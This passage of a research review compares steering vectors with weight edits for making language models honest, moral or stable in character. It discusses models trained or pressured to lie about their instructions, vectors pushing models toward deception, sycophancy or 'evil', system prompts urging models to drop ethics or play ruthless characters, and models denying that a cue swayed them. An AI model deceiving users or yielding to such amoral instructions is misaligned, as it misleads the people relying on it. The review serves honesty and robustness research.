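One is directional agreement. Each training question gives a difference between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun calculates the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and its cosine similarity with each is 0.95. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32. This second vector leaves out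 most of the difference between the two answers to either question. An honesty vector would have this problem if, for instance, admitting a mistake and refusing to invent a statistic involved very different directions.

The other measure is how well the two groups of activations separate along the line through their averages. A standard index divides the distance between the averages by the spread within each group. If the averages are 4 apart and each group has a spread of 1, the index is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the spread is 4, the index is 1 and many examples of one group lie among those of the other, so adding the same vector to every example can't work well for all of them.

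Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is a correlation across behaviours in one older model. A developer can at least calculate both measures before steering. Good scores don't guarantee success on unfamiliar prompts, though, because training examples from similar situations can agree closely with one another and still leave out other kinds of dishonesty.

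Herbster and colleagues' results loosely fit this account, since honesty steering helped less on Qwen, where the two groups overlapped more. But Qwen also started with a higher score, which left less room for improvement.

Braun also built vectors from seven types of training prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. This seems to conflict with Herbster and colleagues' view that better training scenarios explain much of their success, but both could be true if changing the form of the prompt matters less than changing the situation it describes.

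### Which behaviours respond

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. The correlation between separation and success was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun, because the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak measured the size of the difference between the two averages without dividing it by the spread. In the example above, their measure would be 4 in both cases, while Braun's would be 4 in one and 1 in the other. Bas and Novak also scored free-form replies instead of choices between two answers. A large gap between averages is therefore a poor sign that a vector will work, but a large gap relative to the spread may still be a good one.

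For each behaviour, Bas and Novak built a vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. The table compares steering with telling the same model to take on the role.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
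| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it can't easily supply facts about Marie Curie's life. If so, honesty should be a good target for steering, since it requires no new facts.

This may not apply to honesty, for several reasons. The misalignment vectors pushed the model towards deception, and making a model lie may be easier than stopping it from lying. The steered text was also poor, with an average coherence of 49.3 against about 88 for prompting. The ranking also changed within the paper, as character types reached higher peak scores than personality traits in a separate experiment that varied the coefficient.

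In that experiment, most behaviours also grew stronger at low to moderate coefficients, then weakened at higher ones as the text degraded. The best coefficient was higher with more training examples, although the researchers illustrate this with only one behaviour, a vegan persona.

### Models trained to lie

Studies that apply several honesty methods to the same models give better evidence on how vectors compare with weight edits. One is *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, which Wang, Treutlein and colleagues published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2025. They used five testbeds in which models make statements they believe to be false. The models had been trained to lie in three testbeds, and the prompt pressured them to lie in the other two.

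The fine-tuning data was unrelated to the lies in the tests. In one type of example, a system prompt tells the model to play a car mechanic who dismisses warning signs such as grinding brakes. The user asks whether the model has any deceptive goals, and the training answer reveals the instructions. In another, the model first gives a deceptive reply and then admits it when the user asks. A model that had learned to lie about one subject could therefore improve only if honesty about other subjects carried over.

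The honesty gains did carry over to unfamiliar prompts. Generic honesty fine-tuning raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65%, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short summary of the study on the website of DAIR.AI, which teaches AI courses. Training the model only to report its own deception in ordinary chat replies raised the average to 52%. The higher figure therefore probably reflects the best training method rather than honesty training in general, but both gains are large.

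Steering did worse, reducing the rate of dishonesty by only about 15%. If that applies to the average over the five testbeds, honesty rose from 27% to about 38%. The steering vector came from a single pair of replies, one admitting to deceptive intent and one denying it. Such a vector is risky by Braun's account, because one pair gives no way to check whether other examples would give a similar vector. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning beat this vector, but much weaker evidence about vectors built from many scenarios.

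The fine-tuning data probably mattered as much as the decision to fine-tune. If a model already answers correctly that elephants are larger than mice, training it on that answer corrects no dishonesty, so it should not make the model more honest elsewhere. The mechanic example is more useful because the model might otherwise have concealed its instructions.

Models trained to lie are also an uncertain test of honesty. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe it is blue, but it may instead have come to believe it is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, research from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that existing models trained to lie often don't hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding. An intervention that restores the right answer in such a model may have changed its beliefs or broken a habit without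 making it more honest.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues partly answer this objection. When asked separately whether their own statements were true, the models could usually tell, scoring between 0.82 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that many of the models kept the true answer, though it doesn't show that every false statement counted as a lie in the tests really was one.

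### Facts that a model has learned to suppress

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* by studying models that were already dishonest. Chinese developers train their models to censor political topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often give false information or refuse to answer, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must know at least some of the facts.

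The researchers collected 90 test questions on 12 topics, with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might contain. The facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, a model without this censorship, and a second model checked them. They tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, generating ten replies to each question. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness and checked which facts the reply mentioned or contradicted.

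The mean-difference vector came from 306 pairs of short conversations. In both conversations of a pair, the model gives the same answer, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the answer follows an instruction to be factual in one and an instruction to be false in the other.

Fine-tuning trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on conversations in which a user asks whether the previous reply was fully honest and unbiased. The model learns to answer that question truthfully, whether or not the reply was deceptive. Neither dataset concerned the censored topics, so any gain on the test questions had to carry over from other subjects. The table also includes several alternatives.

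| Method | Qwen 32B: score | Qwen 32B: replies with a false claim (%) | Qwen 8B: score | Qwen 8B: replies with a false claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 36.6 | 17.2 | 45.4 |
| Steering vector | 59.5 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 46.4 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9 | 40.2 | 37.0 |
| Refusal direction removed from weights | 55.2 | 23.4 | 26.1 | 57.8 |
| System prompt asking for the truth | 52.3 | 35.2 | 19.8 | 36.2 |
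| 16 example answers in the prompt | 66.1 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 48.4 |
| Continuing a written transcript | 62.9 | 16.9 | 34.8 | 29.4 |

Steering with the vector beat fine-tuning by 7.5 points on the larger model but trailed it by 14.3 points on the smaller one, so testing only one model would not have shown which method worked better on the other. The difference is even clearer when all ten replies to a question are pooled. On the smaller model, the share of facts recovered rose from 26.5% to 39.5% with steering and to 73.2% with fine-tuning. On the larger one, it rose from 68.8% to 84.9% with steering and to 77.3% with fine-tuning.

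Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may be more heavily censored or less capable, and that this affects how well some methods work. The models also differ in other ways. For example, the smaller one keeps writing out its reasoning even when the researchers try to switch that off. Two models are too few to identify which difference caused the reversal.

The honesty score also combines several changes. On the smaller model, steering raised the score by almost nine points. Refusals fell from 17.6% to 9.7%, but the share of replies with a false claim stayed at about 46%. Steering therefore seems to have made the model more willing to answer without making it less likely to say something false. Fine-tuning reduced both refusals and false claims.

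Removing the refusal direction shows the same problem more clearly. This method finds the direction in activation space associated with refusing harmful requests, deletes it from the weights, and then briefly trains the model to repair any damage. On the smaller model it almost eliminated refusals, but the share of replies with a false claim rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. Comparing weight edits with steering vectors can also be misleading, since this edit removes a direction that researchers found in the activations. Its scores were within about four points of the steering vector's on both models.

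Some of the gains may have little to do with honesty. On development questions, fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary chat dataset, also made the models more truthful, though less than fine-tuning on the honesty data did. Filling the prompt with unrelated chat replies helped too. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such methods may work by weakening the effects of the models' censorship training. Training on the Alpaca questions with answers rewritten by DeepSeek, another Chinese model, gave little or no benefit, so the models may have learned how openly to reply from the original answers.

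The comparison is fairer than most, because the researchers tested both methods on the same questions with the same judge and tuned both on the same ten development questions. However, they chose the fine-tuning data from nine honesty datasets but tried only two ways of building the steering vector and two depths for adding it. A wider search might have improved the steering results. For Llama-3.3-70B, Herbster and colleagues found the best layer about a third of the way through the model, which neither depth would have covered.

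Two prompting methods beat both interventions on the 32B model. One gave the model 16 example answers, and the other asked it to continue a transcript in which an "unbiased AI" replies. The transcript method also raised the score of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 from 15.3 to 82.6. Casademunt and colleagues did not try steering or fine-tuning on the largest models because they would have required too much hardware.

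### What an equal test would need

The newer activation methods have produced strong results on unfamiliar prompts. StTP, which moves only dishonest-looking tokens to a fixed target, raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%, but Herbster and colleagues did not compare it with a weight edit. Ackerman compared the two approaches and found that training an honesty vector into the weights worked better than adding it to the activations, but tested only one older model on a few dozen prompts.

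Comparing gains across studies doesn't help much either, because the models, tests and training data were all different. The studies also started from different levels of honesty, so the ranking depends on how the gain is measured. Anthropic's fine-tuning raised honesty by more points, 38 (from 27% to 65%) compared with about 28 for StTP. But StTP removed a larger share of the answers that were not honest, 59% compared with 52%.

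In a fair experiment, researchers would build every intervention from the same set of contrasting scenarios. The interventions should include a mean-difference vector, a vector trained by gradient descent, and LoRA adapters of several ranks. The researchers could then increase the strength of each intervention until the model lost the same small amount of general ability, such as one point on MMLU, and compare honesty at those strengths.

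The test prompts should come from situations that were not used to choose the layer or strength, or to train the model. MASK, the censored questions and a game such as *Among Us* would cover three different reasons to lie. The researchers would need to test several model families, since the ranking reversed between two Qwen models, and use several random seeds for anything they trained. Comparisons with a random vector of the same length and an adapter trained on ordinary chat would show how much of each gain came from merely disturbing the model. The results should also include the share of prompts on which an honest answer became dishonest, because Tan and colleagues showed that an average can hide large differences between prompts.

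If the trained vector matched the adapter on unfamiliar prompts and both beat the mean-difference vector, their advantage would come from training, not from editing weights. If the adapter led only on prompts like those in its training set, it would probably have learned incidental features of the scenarios. Clark's case for weight edits would be much stronger if the adapter stayed ahead of the trained vector on all three kinds of unfamiliar prompt.

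## Direct comparisons on moral choices and character traits

Researchers have rarely tested a weight change and an activation change on the same moral task. Clark did so with AntiPaSTO, which beat activation addition on everyday dilemmas, but the activation vector may have been too weak to have any effect. *Geometry of Values*, which reversed preferences between honesty, justice and autonomy, included no steering vector. A few other experiments compare the two approaches directly, and their results conflict.

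### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (ICLR 2026) reports the results most favourable to weight edits. The researchers had a model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asked for a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and then under one that asked for the opposite. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set of answers, without the system prompts, and used the difference between the two copies' weights as a contrastive weight edit. For comparison, they also steered with persona vectors, which are mean-difference vectors for character traits.

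On sycophancy questions unlike those in the training data, the vectors had surprisingly little effect. The weight edit worked better, especially at changing the content of answers and not just their tone. The researchers also steered models towards being "evil" and gave them multiple-choice questions with an ethical and an unethical option. When the models answered directly, the weight edit's effect carried over better than the vector's. When they reasoned first, the results depended heavily on the exact format, but models steered with the vector more often gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning.

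In another test, the researchers wanted a model to keep refusing harmful requests after training on school mathematics problems, which it should always answer. They built both interventions from a narrow set of flagrantly harmful questions, then tested the model on harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. The weight edit worked, but the vector did not. However, mixing the refusal examples into the mathematics training also generalized surprisingly well to these requests, so the weight edit may not have been necessary.

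These results show that one kind of weight edit can beat an ordinary persona vector, but not that the advantage comes from editing weights. The researchers trained the edit but not the vector, and they tried no other activation method.

### Lowering authority without lowering care

Clark tried the same kind of weight edit on moral judgments in 2026 and posted the results in an online forum comment. Clark wanted to make a model give less weight to authority without changing its concern for care. The edit used a DeLoRA adapter, a variant of LoRA that trains the size of a weight change separately from its direction. The table gives the average change in log-odds for three of the methods. The last column divides the change in care by the change in authority, so a lower number means less spillover.

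| Method | Authority | Care | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | −0.89 | −0.49 | 0.55 |
| Mean-difference vector | −1.93 | −1.72 | 0.89 |
| Engineered prompt | −2.98 | −1.64 | 0.55 |

If a model was evenly split on a question about authority, these changes would lower the probability of the pro-authority answer from 50% to about 29%, 13% and 5%. The prompt had by far the largest effect and, relative to that effect, changed other values no more than the weight edit did. The vector lowered care almost as much as authority, which suggests that it weakened the model's moral judgments in general.

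Clark gives the same log-odds figures for 12 activation methods, whose spillover ratios ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. The weight edit's lower ratio is probably not just a result of its small effect, because an activation method with an effect of about the same size lowered authority by 0.83 and care by 0.70, a ratio of 0.84. This is the best evidence in the comparison that the weight edit was more selective, but it is still weak. The standard deviation of the weight edit's effect on care, 0.60, was larger than the effect itself, and Clark does not say how many questions the averages cover.

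Clark's composite score ranks the methods differently. It is called Surgical Informedness, after a statistic that subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections. Here it apparently rewards flips on questions about authority and penalises flips elsewhere. Clark reports one value for steering forward and one for steering in reverse. The comment gives no formula, but wherever it reports both values, this one reproduces the score to within rounding:

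score = 100 × (forward + reverse)/2 × mass²

The mass appears to be the probability that the model still gives to the valid answers, as in Clark's earlier Steering F1.

| Method | Forward | Reverse | 100 × mass² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | 0.32 | 1.00 | 80.1 | 52.9 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.34 | 1.00 | 49.0 | 32.8 |
| Weight edit | 0.02 | 0.37 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| Engineered prompt | 0.50 | −0.02 | 71.7 | 17.4 |

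Directional ablation, which removes a direction from the activations instead of adding one, scored highest. The scores cover 13 activation methods, one more than the log-odds figures do. The weight edit beat the prompt and five of these methods but trailed the other eight, including the plain mean-difference vector. Its narrow lead over the prompt comes entirely from the mass term. Without that term, the prompt would score 24 and the weight edit about 19. Steering in the forward direction, presumably the one meant to lower authority, produced almost no net benefit in flipped answers (a forward value of 0.02).

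The two measures disagree partly because a weak intervention can shift the log-odds selectively but flip few answers. Clark ran the weight edit at a weaker setting than intended. The limit on how far it could change the model's predictions was 0.5 instead of 1.0, and Clark expected a larger effect from a planned rerun. The weak setting probably lowered the edit's flip scores, but it also helped keep the mass near 100.

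Relative to its average effect on authority, the weight edit was the least consistent method by this measure, with a standard deviation of 65% of the average, compared with 58% for the mean-difference vector and 40% for the prompt. An AI-generated caption in the comment presents the weight edit as the most consistent because its standard deviation was the smallest in absolute terms, at 0.58, but a weaker intervention will usually have a smaller spread.

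It is also unclear whether all the rows come from the same model. The scores for the activation methods and the prompt come from an earlier run on Qwen3.5-4B. Clark does not name the model used for the weight edit, and had first tried the method on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. If the models differed, we can learn very little about the methods from the comparison. Even if the model was the same, this is a single informal test of one adapter, and a rerun at matched strength could change the ranking.

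### Moral training and a vector taken from it

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained models to behave morally and then tested whether adding one vector could reproduce the effect. The training used reinforcement learning to adjust LoRA adapters while the model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. The opponent cooperated at first and then copied the model's previous move.

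Singh compared two rewards:

reward = game payoff + 0.5 × action score

reward = game payoff + 0.5 × reasoning score

The action score depends on whether the model's moves follow a moral rule. For the reasoning score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the model's moral reasoning from 0 to 4, based partly on whether it supported the chosen move. In the main experiment, a quarter of the training episodes also included an instruction to adopt an amoral persona.

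The test was quite different from the game and had 205 short scenarios about matters such as deception, corruption and the allocation of scarce resources, each with four possible actions. An action's score was the average of its ratings, from 0 to 1, for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, so lower is better. Singh ran each scenario normally and under five kinds of system instruction that urged the model to set ethics aside, including appeals to expertise, direct orders and requests to play a ruthless fictional character.

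On Gemma-2-27B, these instructions raised the untrained model's score by 0.175 on average. The rise was only 0.030 after training with the reasoning score and 0.045 after training with the action score. It was 0.168 for a model trained on random rewards with the same exposure to amoral personas, hardly better than for the untrained model. These figures are averages over five training seeds. They are good evidence that the moral content of the reasoning reward mattered. The effect of the action score is harder to explain, because Gemma already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds and the action score was therefore positive in only 10 of 3,040 training samples. Singh acknowledges that some other property of a rare reward might account for part of this effect.

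To build the vector, Singh ran the untrained model and the one trained with the reasoning score on the same prompts containing amoral instructions. Singh subtracted the untrained model's average activation at layer 21 from the trained model's, scaled the resulting vector to length 1, and added it to the untrained model at every token with a coefficient of 2,000. This lowered the average rise in the score from 0.173 to 0.054, a reduction equal to 83% of the improvement from training.

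Singh reports that the vector recovered about 94% of the improvement from training when fictional role-play was left out, but only 29% on fictional role-play. These figures are not comparable, because the 29% is the fall in the untrained model's raw score, from 0.280 to 0.198, rather than a share of the improvement from training. Training didn't fully protect the model against fictional characters either. The table shows the raw scores, with the four other kinds of instruction averaged together.

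| Instruction | Untrained | Untrained plus vector | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| Fictional character | 0.280 | 0.198 | 0.167 |
| Other four, average | 0.224 | 0.092 | 0.052 |

Instructions to play a fictional character raised the score by 0.220 in the untrained model, 0.139 with the vector and 0.122 after training. The vector therefore reduced the rise by 0.081 and training reduced it by 0.098, so the vector achieved 83% of training's reduction. The same calculation for the other four kinds of instruction also gives about 83%, not 94%. So fictional role-play is hard for both methods, and the vector doesn't seem much less effective against it than its overall result suggests.

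The trained model did worst when told to play well-known characters. It scored 0.151 and 0.167 with two named characters, compared with 0.048 for a generic fictional role, which was close to its normal score. Singh had left the two named characters out of training, which could explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because in a smaller experiment, models trained without any amoral personas also resisted the generic role much better than the named ones.

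Singh attributes the difficulty to competing attention heads. In the trained model, switching off 38 of 160 heads one at a time lowered the score under fictional role-play by more than 0.02, while switching off 25 others raised it by more than 0.02. But the test used only 30 scenarios, and scores typically varied by 0.15 to 0.30 between them, so many changes as small as 0.02 could be noise.

The comparison favours the vector because Singh computed it from the same 205 scenarios and five instructions used to test it, and chose its coefficient based on the test results. The trained model learned from a game, so its behaviour had to generalise to the scenarios. A vector built from other scenarios might recover less.

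However, the vector disturbed other moral judgments less than training did. On 200 simple questions about right and wrong, the untrained model was correct 78.0% of the time, the steered model 74.5% and the trained model 67.9%. With so few questions, the steered model's drop of 3.5 points could be chance, but the trained model's drop of about ten points is probably real.

Doubling the coefficient to 4,000 made the steered model behave worse when nobody was trying to corrupt it, with a score of 0.084. The vector scored better than training on both measures, as the average rise fell to 0.016 and accuracy was 72.5%. But the average rise measures only the gap between normal behaviour and behaviour under pressure, so it also shrinks when normal behaviour gets worse. At 16,000 the gap was zero because the model no longer gave a readable answer to any scenario.

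Telling the untrained model to put ethics first worked poorly compared with either method. In the smaller experiment, placing a safety instruction before the amoral one lowered the score only slightly under fictional role-play, from 0.265 to 0.252, and raised it from 0.201 to 0.270 under direct orders to ignore ethics.

Singh's vector can't replace the training, which has to happen before the vector exists, but it is useful as evidence about what the adapter learned. One constant shift reproduces most of the adapter's protective effect in these scenarios, so the input-dependent part may matter less here than Clark's argument for weight edits implies. A vector that contrasted the trained model's own activations with and without the amoral instructions had no effect, so the training seems to have supplied a direction that this simpler contrast doesn't capture. Singh tested steering only on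 Gemma-2-27B, and the training worked less well on the smaller Gemma model, where fictional characters still fully overcame it.

### Character traits at matched capacity

An adapter and a vector can also differ in their number of trained parameters, and an AI agent tried to remove that difference in one study. The study was part of an experiment that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the central question of a paper that was not yet public, six days and $3,000 of model credits. One of the researchers who wrote that paper then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

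The paper was *Persona Cartography*, which trained adapters for the Big Five traits. The agent had to find out whether a model's character can be broken down, measured and controlled through weight changes. It chose five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and tested weight directions for them on Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3. Late in the project, it gave a rival steering method the same training budget, and the result overturned its main claim. Its final paper reported that weight changes were no better than activation changes when both had the same capacity.

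That conclusion went against the agent's instructions, which described activation steering as flawed and asked for a weight-based method. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make its paper look better. But they give no scores for the matched comparison, and they criticized the agent more generally for rejecting promising ideas after small, underpowered tests. Such tests can easily miss a real difference between two methods.

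Reviewer David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute gave the paper 2 out of 6, a clear rejection. Africa objected that the traits looked hand-picked and that the findings did not hold when the agent expanded the list to ten. The training texts were few, and the agent had written them itself or generated them with the model under study, without justifying their number or coverage. The paper had no control adapter trained on ordinary instructions, so some of the effects might have come from fine-tuning in general. Africa also found the writing so dense and hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

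The most serious objection to this comparison is that the agent measured traits mainly by counting how many of the generated words appeared on a list for each trait, after training the models on text typical of that trait. A model could therefore score well just by repeating the right vocabulary. This measure may also hide the supposed advantage of weight edits, because a vector that adds cheerful words to every reply would score as well as an adapter that makes the model cheerful only when appropriate.

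Africa was not a neutral judge, having helped write the paper the agent was competing with and knowing that an AI had done the work. But the agent's own automated reviews raised most of the same problems. The matched-capacity result deserves little weight by itself, though it agrees with the better-controlled tests in *Why Steering Works*, where a trained vector did at least as well as LoRA on simple concepts.

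*Persona Cartography* includes a small comparison of three ways to keep Llama 3.1 8B's openness low through 15-turn conversations: a trait adapter, a system prompt and activation capping, which stops an activation from passing a set limit along one direction. The system prompt lowered openness at first, but the model drifted back towards its usual level. The adapter and the cap both kept openness low throughout, and the model's replies were slightly more coherent with the adapter.

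The researchers did not match the strengths of the three interventions, so the difference in coherence may only reflect a tighter cap. The difference in stability is more informative. The adapter and the cap both keep acting on the model's computation as the conversation grows, whereas the accumulating text can weaken the effect of a system prompt. Intervening inside the network seems to have mattered more for keeping a trait stable than the choice between changing weights and changing activations.

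## What a changed answer to a moral dilemma shows

Clark counts flipped answers as evidence that a weight edit has made a model more honest, and researchers who steer with vectors draw similar conclusions from shifted answers. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), which studies how models handle dilemmas posted on Reddit, states the assumption behind this work, that a model's choices reveal its values.

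A flipped answer is good evidence of a changed value only if the answer changes by more than chance or wording would explain, in the intended direction and for the intended reason. The change should also appear when the question is asked in another form, and in the model's behavior.

### Yes, No and the order of the options

A model's "yes" may reflect a judgment, a bias towards the word "yes", or a bias towards whichever option comes first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these influences by asking about each dilemma in forms that should get opposite answers.

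Take the friend who is cheating on his girlfriend. One form asks whether you approve of telling her, so Yes means telling. The other asks whether you oppose telling her, so No means telling. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses to tell in the first form, and p₋ the probability in the second. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋.

The model's leaning is z, and the pull of the word Yes is b. The figures below are invented.

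| | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Edit that favours telling | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Edit that favours Yes | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 |

A researcher who uses only the first form will see both edits flip the answer from No to Yes. Using both forms shows that only one edit changed the model's leaning. Clark's honesty score includes some dilemmas where honesty favours Yes and others where it favours No. This mix reduces the problem, but removes it fully only if the two groups are equally large and equally easy to flip.

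The order of the options adds a second bias. Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with 1.35 million queries in all. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, b was −0.91 when Yes came first, close to the largest possible bias. The reported components imply that b was about −0.49 when No came first. The average of the two, −0.70, is the bias towards the word "no", and half their difference, −0.21, is the bias towards the option printed last.

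Swapping questions and options doesn't reveal every bias. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, looked almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions, with a b of −0.08. When Huang replaced Yes and No with neutral labels like A and B, the model favoured whichever label stood for approval, by 0.42. In a yes-or-no question, the word and the verdict always go together, so a bias towards one can hide a bias towards the other.

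These biases matter most where flips are most likely. Huang models the two probabilities as

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s),

where θ is the model's leaning on a separate rating scale, m is the strength of the bias, s is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other, and σ is the function that turns a log-odds score into a probability. If m and s are both 0.2, a model with no leaning chooses to tell 73% of the time in one form and 27% in the other. With a leaning of 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. An edit that only strengthens a bias can therefore flip many close dilemmas and leave the clear ones alone, which is also what a modest change in values would do.

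Older and smaller models, which most steering experiments use, can be very sensitive to the order of the answer options. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reversed the answer scale on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% of its answers on the racism test, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism test. Both were also among the least consistent models on the morality test.

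Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents every pair of situations in both orders. Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses Scherrer and colleagues' six forms of each MoralChoice question and repeats each form ten times. It also reports how many scenarios are close to an even split, where answers flip most easily.

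### Pushing in both directions

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's usual choices with its choices when the prompt favours one option or the other. The study used only prompts, not vectors or weight edits. In one *DailyDilemmas* scenario, an injured footballer must decide whether to play an important match. The researchers added "I personally would prefer the option that prioritizes courage" to the prompt, then replaced "courage" with the value behind the other option.

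They used seven kinds of cue on five families of models, with and without reasoning. On 358 items from *DailyDilemmas*, a cue changed the choice rate by 12.3 percentage points on average. Repeating the test without a cue changed it by 2.5 points, so most of the change came from the cue. Cues towards honesty flipped 23.1% of the answers that had gone against honesty and 3.8% of those that had already favoured it. Few people would say that one sentence in a prompt had changed a model's values, so a similar flip rate from a vector or an adapter is weak evidence of such a change.

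The two pushes can also have unequal effects. Suppose a model picks the honest option 60% of the time. A push towards honesty raises this to 80%, and an equal push towards loyalty lowers it to 55%. In log-odds, the first push moves the model by 0.98 and the second by only 0.20. A researcher who tried only the first would conclude that the model was easy to steer.

On *DailyDilemmas*, 18.5% of the combinations of model, value and cue showed a significant difference of this kind. Among combinations where the model had no clear preference beforehand, 8.8% did, or 3.4% after correcting for the number of tests. Unequal effects were much more common when models had to choose which group of people to save, appearing in about 44% of the combinations with no clear preference. The evidence for everyday dilemmas is therefore modest, but checking both directions takes little effort.

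Cues also backfired in the life-saving task, where 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue, compared with 0.2% on *DailyDilemmas*. The researchers asked models about a sample of backfires from the life-saving task and from a test of social bias. In 78% of the significant cases, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them, so asking a model why its answer changed is a poor way to find out.

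Blandfort and colleagues describe their audit as a test of choice behaviour, not a direct measure of values. The same caution applies to steering with positive and negative coefficients. If the answers shift smoothly in both directions, steering controls the answer, but it may do so through something other than the intended value.

### Two opposed vectors with the same effect

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested whether a vector changes a model's reasons in the way its name implies. They built vectors for Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. Their competing-target test compares each vector with one built the same way for the opposing theory.

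The researchers built the vectors from 64 situations, half from MoralChoice and half from MoReBench. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B for a decision and its reasons, then added an instruction to apply one of the theories, with a definition. Each vector came from the difference in layer 20 activations with and without the instruction. They repeated this with different subsets of situations, two positions for the instruction and three ways of computing a direction, which made 48 vectors per model. They used ten random vectors per model as controls.

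The researchers added the vectors at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the reply, and tested them on eight new situations. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every reply for both theories. For each theory, a reply could get up to two points for using the theory's standard, two for applying it to the situation and two for basing the conclusion on it, but none for merely naming the theory. The researchers then divided the total by six.

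A vector's specificity is its own theory's score under that vector minus the same theory's score under the rival vector. In the invented example below, the Kantian vector's specificity is 0.67 − 0.65 = 0.02, and the utilitarian vector's is 0.63 − 0.62 = 0.01.

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.65 | 0.63 |

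The Kantian vector raised the Kantian score by 0.17, but the utilitarian vector raised it by almost as much, so the increase is not specific to the Kantian vector. A test that measured only the Kantian score under the Kantian vector would miss this, and the vector would seem to work. A comparison with random vectors would miss it too, because they do not encode a request for ethical reasoning and so might raise neither the Kantian nor the utilitarian score.

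Before scoring the new situations, Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, or half a point on the scoring scale. No vector type reached it at either positive strength in any of the three models, and the upper confidence bounds were at most 0.05. Prompting for one theory or the other separated the scores by 0.74 to 0.98. At the higher strength, the two opposed vectors produced identical replies in 5% of cases on Llama, 8% on OLMo and 31% on Qwen.

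The test used only eight situations, but the researchers repeated it for one type of vector on 24 more. Across all 32, specificity averaged 0.021 on Llama, 0.012 on OLMo and 0.001 on Qwen.

In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or fake evidence. OLMo chose to follow the policy whether it was unsteered, steered with either vector, or given a Kantian prompt. Only the prompt changed its reasons much, raising the Kantian score from 0.83 to 1 and lowering the utilitarian score from 0.83 to 0. Counting only changed decisions would have missed this difference.

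### What the two vectors share

The Kantian and utilitarian vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90. For example, if the Kantian vector were (4, 1) and the utilitarian vector were (4, −1), their cosine similarity would be 0.88. Their average, (4, 0), is what they share, and half their difference, (0, 1), is what separates them. The part that separates them is 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length in this example, and it was 5% to 8% in the real vectors.

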